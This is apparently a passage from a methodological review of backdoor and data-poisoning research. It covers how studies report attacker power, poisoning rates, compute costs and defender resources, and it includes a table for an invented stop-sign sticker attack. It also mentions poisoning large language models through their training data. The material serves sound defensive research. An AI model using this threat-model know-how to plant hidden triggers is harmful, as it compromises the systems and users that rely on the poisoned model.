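The threat model in *SCR* is clear, but it allows the attacker to change labels "when required by the attack", so the results can come from attackers with different powers. It would help to state how much control over labels each result required.

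The poisoning rate should also match the attacker a study assumes. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a low rate makes sense for an outsider who has to avoid notice, but a malicious model builder could poison most or all of the data. A defence tested only at 1% may fail against the builder, so the paper tests both low and high rates.

It is also useful to know how much compute an attack needs. *Pick Your Poison* reports about 76 hours of GPU time to select the poison for one small benchmark. Many attackers could manage that, but a method that took 76,000 hours would be realistic for very few.

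The table shows how a paper might report an invented attack with stickered stop signs and the defence tested against it.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Outsider whose photographs the company collects |
| Control over samples and labels | Adds photographs; the company's staff label them |
| Control over code, training and weights | None |
| Poisoning budget | 100 of 10,000 photographs (1%), and 100 of 1,000 in the target class (10%) |
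| Knowledge of the victim | Knows the type of network, but has none of the company's data |
| Knowledge of the defence | Tested both with and without it |
| Source of the trigger in use | Attacker puts a sticker on a real sign |
| Cost to the attacker | 20 GPU hours and 100 uploads |
| What the defender has | All the training data and 200 trusted photographs |
| Results without the defence | Clean accuracy and attack success, averaged over ten runs, with the spread |
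| Results with the defence | The same figures, the running time, and the clean accuracy when there is no attack |

Most of the entries on results follow the guidelines that Abad and colleagues propose. They also want a public list of standard results, so researchers don't have to repeat each other's experiments. Such a list would need a separate ranking for each threat model. Their own experiments didn't all use the same one, and ranking a data filter against a method that repairs weights wouldn't help the delivery company much, because it can use only one of them on its downloaded model.
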